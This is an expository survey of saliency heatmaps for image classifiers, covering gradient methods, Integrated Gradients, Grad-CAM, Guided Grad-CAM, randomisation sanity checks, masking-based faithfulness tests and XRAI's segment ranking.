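# Refining image saliency explanations with segmentation, and whether refinement can recover how the model decided

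## How heatmaps explain an image classifier, and what refining them means

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "goldfish" or "ambulance". Most modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned parameters, and reading those parameters does not show why a particular picture received its label. A saliency explanation partly answers this with a heatmap (also called a saliency map or attribution map), which scores each pixel or region by how much it contributed to the model's output. People usually view the heatmap as a colour overlay on the original image, with red for the highest scores.

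Raw heatmaps are often hard to read. Some show scattered bright dots, and others show a soft blob that extends past the object's edge. For more than a decade, researchers have worked on refinement, meaning any step that makes a heatmap sharper, cleaner or better aligned with objects. Refined maps usually look better, but it is much less clear that they describe the model better, because of what the numbers in a heatmap represent.

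### The classifier and its gradient

Researchers developed most of these methods for convolutional networks. The network receives a colour image as a grid with three numbers per pixel. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the grid, and each filter's responses form a new grid, called a channel. Filters in early layers respond to edges and textures, and filters in later layers respond to larger patterns such as parts of objects. After most layers the network replaces negative values with zero (ReLU), and at several points it shrinks the grids by pooling neighbouring cells. The final layers combine the resulting values into a score $S_c$ for each class $c$. A softmax function then converts these class scores into probabilities that add up to one.

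In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) set out to explain a network that is small by today's standards. It has five convolutional layers, the first with 64 channels and the other four with 256, followed by fully connected layers that output 1,000 class scores. It was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs.

Their argument for using gradients begins with a case where the answer is obvious. Suppose the class score were just a weighted sum of the pixel values, $S_c(I) = w^\top I + b$. The size of each weight would then say how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any particular image $I_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by one:

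$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The weights are now the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains the network, delivers all of them in a single backward pass. Since each pixel has three colour values $k$, the map keeps the largest derivative of the three and ignores its sign:

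$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}}\right|$$

The gradient at a pixel measures how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker while all the others stayed the same. This is sensitivity, which is easy to mistake for contribution. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a photograph of a cat and a dog. The derivative of the cat's probability is not zero on the dog, because changing the dog changes the output for "dog" and the probabilities must add up to one. Simonyan and colleagues avoided this effect by taking derivatives of the score before the softmax, but gradient maps still tend to trace the edges of both animals, whichever class is being explained.

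In the opposite error, called saturation, a feature that determined the output has a gradient of zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a toy network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

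On real photographs the plain gradient map is grainy, and researchers have disagreed about why. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) gives three possible explanations. The network may really rely on scattered pixels, in which case the map is accurate. The derivative may change sharply for no meaningful reason, since a ReLU network is made of linear pieces with different slopes. Or saturation may hide the pixels that matter. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) examined these changes by tracking the derivative at one pixel while moving the image along a path so short that its two ends look the same to a person. The network classified every image on the path correctly, but the derivative still varied widely.

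Later theory supports them. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that taking a gradient amplifies fine, rapidly varying detail, while averaging over disturbed inputs damps it. For example, the derivative of $\sin(\omega x)$ is $\omega\cos(\omega x)$, so a faster ripple makes up a larger share of the gradient. But the truthful-map explanation still applies in some cases. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, note that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, in which case some of the grain is signal.

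The remedy of Smilkov and colleagues, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient map, repeats this $n$ times and takes the average:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\big)$$

They found that noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values worked well, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still applies the method with almost the same settings. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the average, with signs kept, is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model. The cleaner map therefore describes that smoothed version rather than the network people actually use.

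### Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation in a different way. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image $x'$ that contains no evidence, usually a black one, and moves in a straight line to the real image $x$, adding up gradients along the way. For pixel $i$ and model output $F$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

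In the toy network the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. That is exactly the change in the output. The same holds in general, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the property has the name completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum, which takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations per image. The choice of baseline affects the scores. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero because the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero. Kapishnikov and colleagues show a black beetle whose body goes unmarked for this reason. Completeness guarantees only the total of the scores, so individual pixel scores can still be erratic.

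Grad-CAM gives up on pixels altogether. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the channels of a late convolutional layer, normally the last, on the reasoning that it has the best balance between meaningful patterns and surviving information about location. Let $A^k$ be the grid of responses in channel $k$, with $Z$ cells. The method averages the gradient of the class score over all cells of a channel to get one weight for that channel, adds up the channels using those weights, and sets negative results to zero:

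$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

The final ReLU sets negative cells to zero because they probably belong to another class in the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without it, the map sometimes spread beyond the target object.

The result is smooth and specific to a class, but it is coarse. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last layer's grid is usually 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*). A 7 by 7 grid gives only 49 values, each covering a block of 32 by 32 pixels, and any finer detail in the displayed heatmap comes from interpolation. Earlier layers have finer grids, for example 56 by 56, but their maps are noisier and less tied to the class. Similarly, low-resolution channels tend to carry more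 information about the class than raw pixel gradients do, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge the limitation of coarse maps in their own example, where the map locates the cat easily but is too blurred to show why the network called it a "tiger cat".

### Segments

Segmentation can supply the outlines a heatmap lacks, using the image itself. It divides the image into connected groups of pixels, and the heatmap can then give each group a single score.

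The older algorithms use colour and edges to divide an image into small segments called superpixels. Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher's method treats each pixel as a node in a graph and links it to its neighbours, weighting each link by how much the two pixels differ. It starts with single pixels and merges two regions only when the difference across their border is small compared with the variation inside them. The segments follow edges well, but their shapes and sizes are very irregular, and the user cannot set how many there are.

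SLIC, from Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011), in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*, gives that control. The user asks for $k$ segments in an image of $N$ pixels, and the algorithm places $k$ centres on a regular grid with spacing $S = \sqrt{N/k}$, nudging each away from any edge it happens to land on. For 100 segments in a 224 by 224 image the spacing is about 22 pixels. Every pixel then joins the nearest centre within a window of $2S$ by $2S$, where "nearest" combines the difference in colour $d_c$ with the distance in the image $d_s$:

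$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2}$$

A larger $m$ makes the segments more compact, but they follow edges less closely. Each centre moves to the average of its pixels, and the two steps repeat. Ten rounds are enough for most images. A last pass attaches stray pixels to a neighbouring segment.

Superpixels are computed without any information about what counts as an object, so a zebra may be split into dozens of pieces. Segment Anything (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, was trained on about a billion example masks to outline objects and their parts. Given a point or a box, it outlines the object or part at that location, and given a grid of points over the whole picture, it outlines nearly everything. Its masks don't include class names.

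SAM and the superpixel algorithms all segment the picture without using the classifier, so the edges of a segment don't show which parts of the picture the classifier relied on. If a classifier recognised leopards by a patch of spots on one flank, a heatmap that gave a leopard-shaped segment a single score would still highlight the whole animal.

### Testing a heatmap by masking

One way to find out whether a region matters is to hide it. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) already describes covering parts of an image and watching the classifier's output. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, turned this kind of masking test into two scores for comparing heatmaps. Rank the $d$ pixels from the highest heatmap score to the lowest, and let $T_i$ be the top $i$ of them. With $p_c$ for the model's probability of the class:

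$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_c(x \text{ without } T_i), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_c(\text{only } T_i)$$

If the heatmap highlights the pixels that matter, removing them makes the probability drop early, so a low deletion score is good. Insertion adds the pixels one by one to an empty image, and a high score is good.

A hidden pixel still needs some value. Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant colour for deletion, but they start insertion from a heavily blurred picture, because pasting regions onto a plain canvas creates new shapes, and an oval patch may lead the classifier to predict a balloon. Sundararajan and colleagues had objected to tests of this kind a year earlier. A masked picture is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may drop just because the picture is strange, and the tester can't tell this apart from a fault in the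 model or the heatmap. The problem is probably milder for deletion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) observes that deletion starts at the real image and stays near it for a while, whereas insertion starts far from it and rewards maps that spread their scores widely.

The scores have become standard despite these objections. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) uses insertion minus deletion to compare methods over four classifiers and 1,000 photographs. The plain gradient scores 0.294, Integrated Gradients 0.374, and a variant of Grad-CAM 0.390. The paper's own method, Ra-NEM, scores 0.494, but it trains a second network to do well on this score, which partly explains its lead. It also did well on a separate test that measures how little of the image has to be hidden to change the prediction. On one of the classifiers, Ra-NEM's score fell from 0.466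 with black filling to 0.261 with blurred filling. The order of the three methods in that comparison stayed the same, which suggests that the scores are better for ranking methods than for measuring any one of them. The scores also depend only on how a heatmap orders the pixels, so they would not change if the values in its top region were ten times higher.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the meaning of "reasoning"

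Masking tests are meant to measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what drives the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. An explanation can have either without the other. Domeniconi and colleagues describe an X-ray classifier whose training images of tumours all have a small cross at the bottom. The cross is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but that nobody wants the model to use. A heatmap that marks the cross is faithful, but a doctor would probably reject it.

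For this reason Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. They also argue that an explanation can help users without being faithful. They imagine an explanation system for text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon make better decisions with its help, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works. Scoring a heatmap by its overlap with a box that someone drew around the object is also an unreliable test of faithfulness. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if a classifier labels an image "car" because of the road, a heatmap that shows the road gets a lower score.

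This confusion is especially likely with refinement, because fitting a heatmap to an object's outline makes it more plausible almost by construction. The heatmap may not become more faithful, and faithfulness is a matter of degree. Selvaraju and colleagues remark that a fully faithful explanation would be the entire description of the model, which nobody could read. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which deals with text, still calls validating faithfulness an open problem, because every test is a proxy with its own assumptions.

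This is difficult partly because "the model's reasoning" has no agreed meaning. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes what a model predicts from how it reaches the prediction, where "how" includes both the cues it uses and the way it reasons from them. For judging heatmaps, it helps to divide "how" further into which part of the image the model uses, which feature of that part it uses, and how it gets from that feature to a prediction.

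"Where" means the regions of the image that matter, and knowing them can be useful. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, and Grad-CAM showed that it relied on the face and hair. In the training pictures, 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors, accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82 to 90 percent.

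"Which feature" means the property that the network detects in that region. A bright patch over a head is equally consistent with hair length, make-up or jaw shape. The researchers used the pattern of the network's mistakes to help them conclude that it had learned a gender stereotype, since the heatmap alone could not show this. Looking inside the network does not automatically reveal which feature it detects, because one channel may respond to several unrelated features, a result of what researchers call superposition.

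"How the model decided" means the computation that combines the features into an answer. An example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows how little we can learn about this computation from a heatmap. Their model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3, with a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley-Shubik, another respected method, gives each input half. Both sets of scores add up to the correct total of 1, but we can't tell from either that the model computes a minimum. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the problem to an assumption behind heatmaps that the parts of an input contribute independently, but they don't in a minimum.

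### What a refinement can draw on

Any detail that a refinement adds to a heatmap has to come from somewhere, and there are only a few places to get it.

Pure post-processing uses only the finished heatmap and the image, so it no longer needs the classifier. One step in *Fusion-CAM* (2026) sets the lowest few percent of a map's values to zero on the assumption that they are background. Smilkov and colleagues cap the highest one percent so that a few extreme pixels do not turn the rest of the picture black. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues used a colour-based segmentation algorithm to grow the heatmap's brightest pixels into a mask of the whole object.

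A refinement can also query the model again. SmoothGrad queries it with each noisy copy of the image, while methods such as LIME hide segments and record how the output changes. These queries can reveal facts about the model that the first heatmap did not contain, but they require more computation and test the model on unusual images.

The remaining source of information is the model's internals. Grad-CAM uses a single layer and averages away most of that layer's gradient information, which leaves much of what the model computes unused. Domeniconi and colleagues, for instance, multiply clean but coarse maps from deep layers by sharp but noisy maps from shallow layers.

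Many published methods mix these sources, so it is hard to tell which one produced an improvement. For example, a method that sums Integrated Gradients within superpixels gets its scores from the model but its crisp outlines from the photograph.

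## Guided Grad-CAM and the test with randomised weights

Guided Grad-CAM sharpens a coarse Grad-CAM map by multiplying it by a much finer map produced by guided backpropagation. Later tests and theory suggest that most of the added detail reflects the photograph, although it appears to reflect the model because both maps come from the network's backward pass.

### Which gradients guided backpropagation drops

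Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, wanted to see which parts of an image excite the later layers of a network. Their procedure is ordinary backpropagation with a change at every ReLU. Let $y_i$ be the value that entered ReLU unit $i$ on the forward pass, and let $R_i$ be the gradient that arrives at the unit from the layer above on the way back. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient if $y_i$ was negative, because the unit was off. An older method called deconvolution ignores $y_i$ and blocks the gradient if $R_i$ itself is negative. Guided backpropagation applies both conditions:

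$$T_i = \mathbb{1}[y_i > 0]\;\mathbb{1}[R_i > 0]\;R_i$$

Here $T_i$ is what the unit passes down, and each $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals one if its condition holds and zero otherwise. Three invented units show the difference:

| Value entering the unit | Gradient arriving | Ordinary | Deconvolution | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

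The unit in the last row was active and counted against the class. Guided backpropagation discards such evidence at every ReLU from there down to the image. Springenberg and colleagues designed it this way to exclude neurons that lower the activation they were visualising. They also noted that the result is no longer a true gradient.

The maps are strikingly clean, with fur, eyes and outlines clearly visible. But Selvaraju and colleagues found that in a picture of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" and the map for "dog" were almost the same. Grad-CAM had the opposite weakness, since it separated the animals but blurred them. They therefore enlarged the Grad-CAM map $L^c$ to the size of the image by interpolation and multiplied it, pixel by pixel, with the guided backpropagation map $G$:

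$$\text{Guided Grad-CAM}^c = \text{enlarged}(L^c) \odot G$$

Grad-CAM determines which areas stay visible, and guided backpropagation adds the detail inside them. Selvaraju and colleagues claimed that the product of the two is both high-resolution and class-specific. For "tiger cat", it shows the cat's stripes, pointed ears and eyes and leaves out the dog in the same image.

They supported the claim with two studies of people. In one, 43 online workers looked at maps for photographs containing two kinds of object and said which kind each map depicted. They were right for 61.23 percent of the Guided Grad-CAM maps and 44.44 percent of the guided backpropagation maps. In the other, 54 workers saw maps from two networks that had both classified an image correctly, and rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2. The ratings favoured the more accurate network by an average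 of 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

These studies measure what people can do with the maps. To measure faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images, recorded how the network's score changed, and correlated the changes with each heatmap. The correlation was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM alone and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM. Adding fine detail to the coarse map therefore raised the correlation by only 0.007, although a test that covers whole patches could hardly have detected any benefit from fine detail.

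### Destroying what the network has learned

If a heatmap depends on what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

In the first test they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down towards the image, and recomputed the heatmaps after each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large network that classifies photographs. They also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the rest intact, and repeated the experiments on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

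For the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. The network has memorised these labels, and on new images it does no better than guessing. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation looks the same for a network trained on these as for one trained on the real diagnoses, it can't have explained how scans relate to diagnoses.

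They used several measures to compare the maps from before and after randomisation. Spearman rank correlation compares how two maps rank the pixels, and they computed it on both the signed scores and their absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. Another measure correlates the directions of edges in the two maps.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights were randomised, so Adebayo and colleagues counted both methods as passing. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not change however much of the network was randomised, even though Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as evidence.

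SmoothGrad maps changed substantially in the test with shuffled labels. SmoothGrad also gives cleaner maps, but it does so by averaging true gradients, without discarding negative ones. A map can therefore be clean and still depend on the model.

Some of the results depend on the similarity measure. With Integrated Gradients, a bird remained recognisable after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised. The correlation of absolute values stayed high, but the correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. Grad-CAM passed the test, but on SSIM its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed, possibly because smooth maps tend to resemble each other locally.

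### Why a map can look right without the model

Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. Its output looked much like a guided backpropagation map. A person who sees a bird's outline in either image may well think it explains why the classifier answered "bird".

They traced part of the resemblance to convolution itself. Take a network with a single 3 by 3 filter $w$, followed by a ReLU and a sum over the whole image. Let $a_q$ be one if the filter's response at position $q$ is positive, and zero otherwise. With $S$ for the network's output and $B(p)$ for the 3 by 3 block of positions around pixel $p$, the gradient at that pixel is

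$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{q \in B(p)} a_q\, w_{q-p}$$

where $w_{q-p}$ is the filter weight for the step from $p$ to $q$. For a given filter, only the nine on-or-off values around the pixel affect the result. Across a plain patch of sky all nine are usually the same, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. At an edge the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. The edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random.

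Integrated Gradients keeps the bird visible for another reason. It multiplies the averaged gradient by the image (minus the baseline), and an image multiplied by noise still looks like the image. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, removed this multiplication. The maps then began to look random from the third layer of randomisation, and their SSIM was almost half that of the ordinary version. For text, randomising the weights changed the method's output even with the multiplication left in.

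Guided backpropagation has no such factor, and its failure needed a separate explanation. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a simple network with random weights it approximately redraws the input. Consider one small patch $y$ of the image and $N$ random filters $w^{(i)}$, each connected to the class score by a random weight $V_i$. All the weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. With many filters, guided backpropagation gives the patch

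$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(V_i,0)\; w^{(i)}\,\mathbb{1}\big[w^{(i)\top}y>0\big] \;\approx\; \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

The active filters all have a positive component along the patch. When the method averages them, their components perpendicular to the patch cancel, leaving a vector in the direction of the patch. Putting the patches back together recovers the image, whichever class the method is explaining. The ordinary gradient uses $V_i$ instead of $\max(V_i,0)$, and since $V_i$ averages to zero, only noise is left. The picture therefore appears because the method drops negative gradients.

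Small filters make this easy. Nie and colleagues calculate that filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours need at most on the order of 1,000 copies to bring the error below 0.1. In their experiments, a convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units.

In a trained network, guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image. Early filters mostly respond to edges, so flat patches drop out, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into most of the convolutional layers of VGG-16, a standard photograph classifier, and left the later layers random. The resulting map looked almost the same as the fully trained network's. A guided backpropagation map therefore contains information about the learned filters, but very little about how the final layers turn the filters'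 responses into a class.

Two of their other experiments show the same weakness in the fully trained network. For each of 10,000 images, they computed maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between the maps. The distance was far smaller for guided backpropagation than for plain gradients, whether VGG-16 had random or trained weights. They also changed a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the trained network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. This changed the plain gradient map a great deal but hardly changed the guided backpropagation map.

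This weakens the claim about the tiger cat. Its stripes are high-contrast edges, which early filters would pick up in almost any network. Grad-CAM can show that the region containing the cat matters for "tiger cat", but the stripes inside that region would probably appear even if the network had classified the image by the shape of the ears.

Other methods that alter backpropagation have a similar problem. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested a range of them, and all except DeepLIFT produced maps that ignored the later layers. Several pass back only positive contributions, which amounts to multiplying matrices with no negative entries. Each multiplication narrows the range of possible directions, until any signal from the later layers produces the same map at a different scale. With one such method, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were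 practically identical.

### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task could have caused the failures. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture. A good heatmap for a trained network should highlight the digit, and an untrained network may also respond most strongly there. The two maps will then look alike even if both are accurate. Photographs with one centred object have a similar problem.

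In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the tester uses. Yona and Greenfeld therefore compare maps across several tasks. Let $S(x;M)$ be the heatmap for image $x$ and model $M$, let $M_t$ be a model trained on task $t$, and let $M'$ be a random model:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x;M_t) - S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t \mid X=x)$$

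They then built tasks for which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random one. In one, half of the digits were missing their bottom half, and the network had to classify each digit as complete or incomplete. In another, each picture held a digit and sometimes an added shape, and they trained separate networks to identify one or the other. They also paired photographs from two groups of categories, such as an espresso and a baboon, and always took the label from the first group. Guided backpropagation passed each time. For a network trained on the pairs, its map highlighted only the espresso, while for a random network it highlighted both halves.

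These results show that guided backpropagation maps can respond to training, so the claim that they never depend on the model is too strong. But Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye on example images, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. They also compared different networks, whereas Nie and colleagues kept the network fixed and changed the class. Both findings can be true, since training on pairs may teach the convolutional layers to suppress baboons, and guided backpropagation would then show this. The objection gives much less support to the idea that the map can separate classes within one network, which Guided Grad-CAM needs for its detail.

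Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) defend these maps differently in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They extend the image-recovery theorem to more methods and to random weights that need not be normally distributed. They argue that random weights leave intact the process that aligns the map with the image, so the insensitivity is expected. When they instead set most of the weights in the top layers to zero, the maps lost much of their content. They conclude that such maps show what information from the image the network uses, rather than how important each pixel is.

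To test the idea, they fed guided backpropagation maps back into an image classifier as if the maps were photographs. When the evidence behind the classifier's original answer stayed largely the same, that answer was more likely to be correct. This suggests the maps retain some useful information about the model, but they don't show which details led it to choose one class over another.

### Repairs, and what a pass establishes

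The order in which the layers are randomised can change the result. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports correlations for one layer of a test network that range from −0.18, when randomisation works upwards from the image, to 0.92, when only that layer is randomised. Starting at the output, as Adebayo and colleagues did, has drawn particular criticism. Zheng and colleagues report that *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) found that this version of the test ranks methods differently from masking tests, and attributed the difference to large activations in the lower layers, which persist through the randomisation and still dominate the map. They dispute this explanation because maps they built from only the smallest activations in the higher layers looked the same.

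Noise in the heatmaps can also distort the comparison. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes how Hedström and colleagues address this by averaging the results over noisy copies of each input.

Researchers still use the test, though some now rely on it less. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it only as a "complementary diagnostic tool" because of its known shortcomings. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers and adds a check that shuffles the image's pixels. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) applies the test to a method whose maps look like the output of an edge detector. Across 100 photographs, maps from trained and fully random networks had a correlation of 0.278, and their highlighted regions overlapped by only 4.2 percent. A map can therefore look like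 an edge drawing and still depend heavily on the weights.

A method can pass the test with randomised weights easily. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) starts from the gradient multiplied by the image, computes this map for every label, and keeps a pixel only if the chosen label gives it a more extreme score than any other label does. In a random network no label has an advantage, so with 1,000 labels all but a few pixels in a thousand become zero, and the method passes because the map is almost blank. The step does use real information about competing labels, but the method passes mostly because of how the step behaves on a random network, rather than on the trained networks people want to explain.

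*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the tests necessary but not sufficient. They aren't sufficient because a method can pass them without explaining anything. An extreme example is a program that draws random dots, using the network's weights as the random seed. It passes because any change to the weights moves the dots. Yona and Greenfeld's objection means that "necessary" also needs qualifying. A method must respond to the model in at least some cases, but one pair of similar maps doesn't prove that it never does.

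Grad-CAM passes the test with randomised weights, but its maps can still leave much about the network's decision unexplained. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$, but the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They count this as robustness, and it may be, since evidence for a dog can survive while stronger evidence for an airliner outweighs it. However, that map doesn't show that the network's answer had changed.

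The test also can't check the outlines that a refinement takes from segments, because those outlines don't depend on the model's weights. Kapishnikov and colleagues report that XRAI, which works with segments, passes the test, but that result concerns only its scores.

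## XRAI and the ranking of image regions

XRAI, which Google researchers introduced in 2019, gives heatmap scores to regions of an image instead of single pixels. It divides the image into segments, sums the Integrated Gradients scores inside each one, and ranks the segments by score per unit of area. People find regions easier to read than scattered pixels. Kapishnikov and colleagues also used regions because a region's total may be more reliable than the score of any one pixel in it.

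### Why a single pixel's score can mislead

To check Integrated Gradients against a known answer, Kapishnikov and colleagues built a classifier for images of only two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 255. Its score is 1 when both pixels equal 127. They assigned random scores between 0 and 0.5 to the other points on a 20 by 20 grid of brightness values and interpolated smoothly between the points. At the peak, changing either pixel slightly makes the score drop sharply, so both pixels matter equally. They generated many such classifiers and required a heatmap to give both pixels a score clearly above zero every time.

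The plain gradient fails because the slope at the top of a peak is zero. Integrated Gradients fails on some of the functions, giving one pixel an attribution of about zero, because its path starts far from the peak, at the black image (0, 0), and runs diagonally to (127, 127). Suppose the function's value is 0.2 at the black image and rises by a total of 0.8 along the path. On the last stretch, each pixel contributes 0.4. On the earlier stretch, the random function happens to slope down in the direction of the first pixel and up in the direction of the second, which adds −0.4 and +0.4. The first pixel's attribution is then 0 and the second's is 0.8.

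Whether this is a fault depends on what the scores are for. Integrated Gradients measures how the output builds up from the baseline, so the model's behaviour far from the image is relevant. Kapishnikov and colleagues wanted scores that reflect the model's behaviour near the real image. They point out that two networks may behave differently far from the image merely because their training started from different random weights.

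In every run the two scores add up to the full rise in the output, as completeness requires. But completeness fixes only the total for an entire image, which here is just the two pixels. Kapishnikov and colleagues took completeness as a reason to trust sums over regions too. They give the example of a real photograph of a cat and a dog, in which the scores for "cat" add up to a positive number inside the box around the cat and a negative number inside the box around the dog. This is encouraging but not guaranteed, because a region's sum need not match the model's response to that region, as Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025) note in *Soft Local Completeness*.

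### How XRAI builds its ranking

XRAI runs Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher's segmentation algorithm six times on an image, with its scale parameter set to 50, 100, 150, 250, 500 and 1,200. Larger values produce larger segments. XRAI drops segments of fewer than 20 pixels and pools the rest, so most pixels belong to about six overlapping segments and the result doesn't depend on one choice of scale. It also widens every segment by 5 pixels to include its edges, because the scores on the two sides of a thin edge are often related.

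XRAI scores pixels using Integrated Gradients with a white baseline as well as the usual black one, because a black baseline alone gives black pixels a score of zero. For a pixel of brightness $x$ between 0 and 1, the factor in front of the integral is $x$ for the black baseline and $x - 1$ for the white one. The absolute values of these factors add up to 1 at every brightness, so both dark and bright pixels can score. But the factors have opposite signs, so a mid-grey pixel's two scores would cancel if its average gradient were the same along both paths. Kapishnikov and colleagues rejected using several random baselines instead because the heatmap would change from run to run.

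The ranking starts with an empty mask $M$. For each remaining segment $s$, XRAI takes the pixels that $M$ doesn't yet cover and averages their scores $A_i$:

$$g_s = \frac{1}{|s \setminus M|}\sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i$$

It adds the segment with the highest average to the mask, recalculates the averages and repeats until the mask covers the image or no segments remain. The order in which regions enter the mask is their ranking. Three invented regions that do not overlap show how this works:

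| Region | Pixels | Sum of scores | Score per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 4 | 0.10 |
| B | 100 | 6 | 0.06 |
| C | 60 | +5 and −5, total 0 | 0 |

XRAI adds A first, then B, then C. If it ranked regions by their totals, B would come first simply because it is large.

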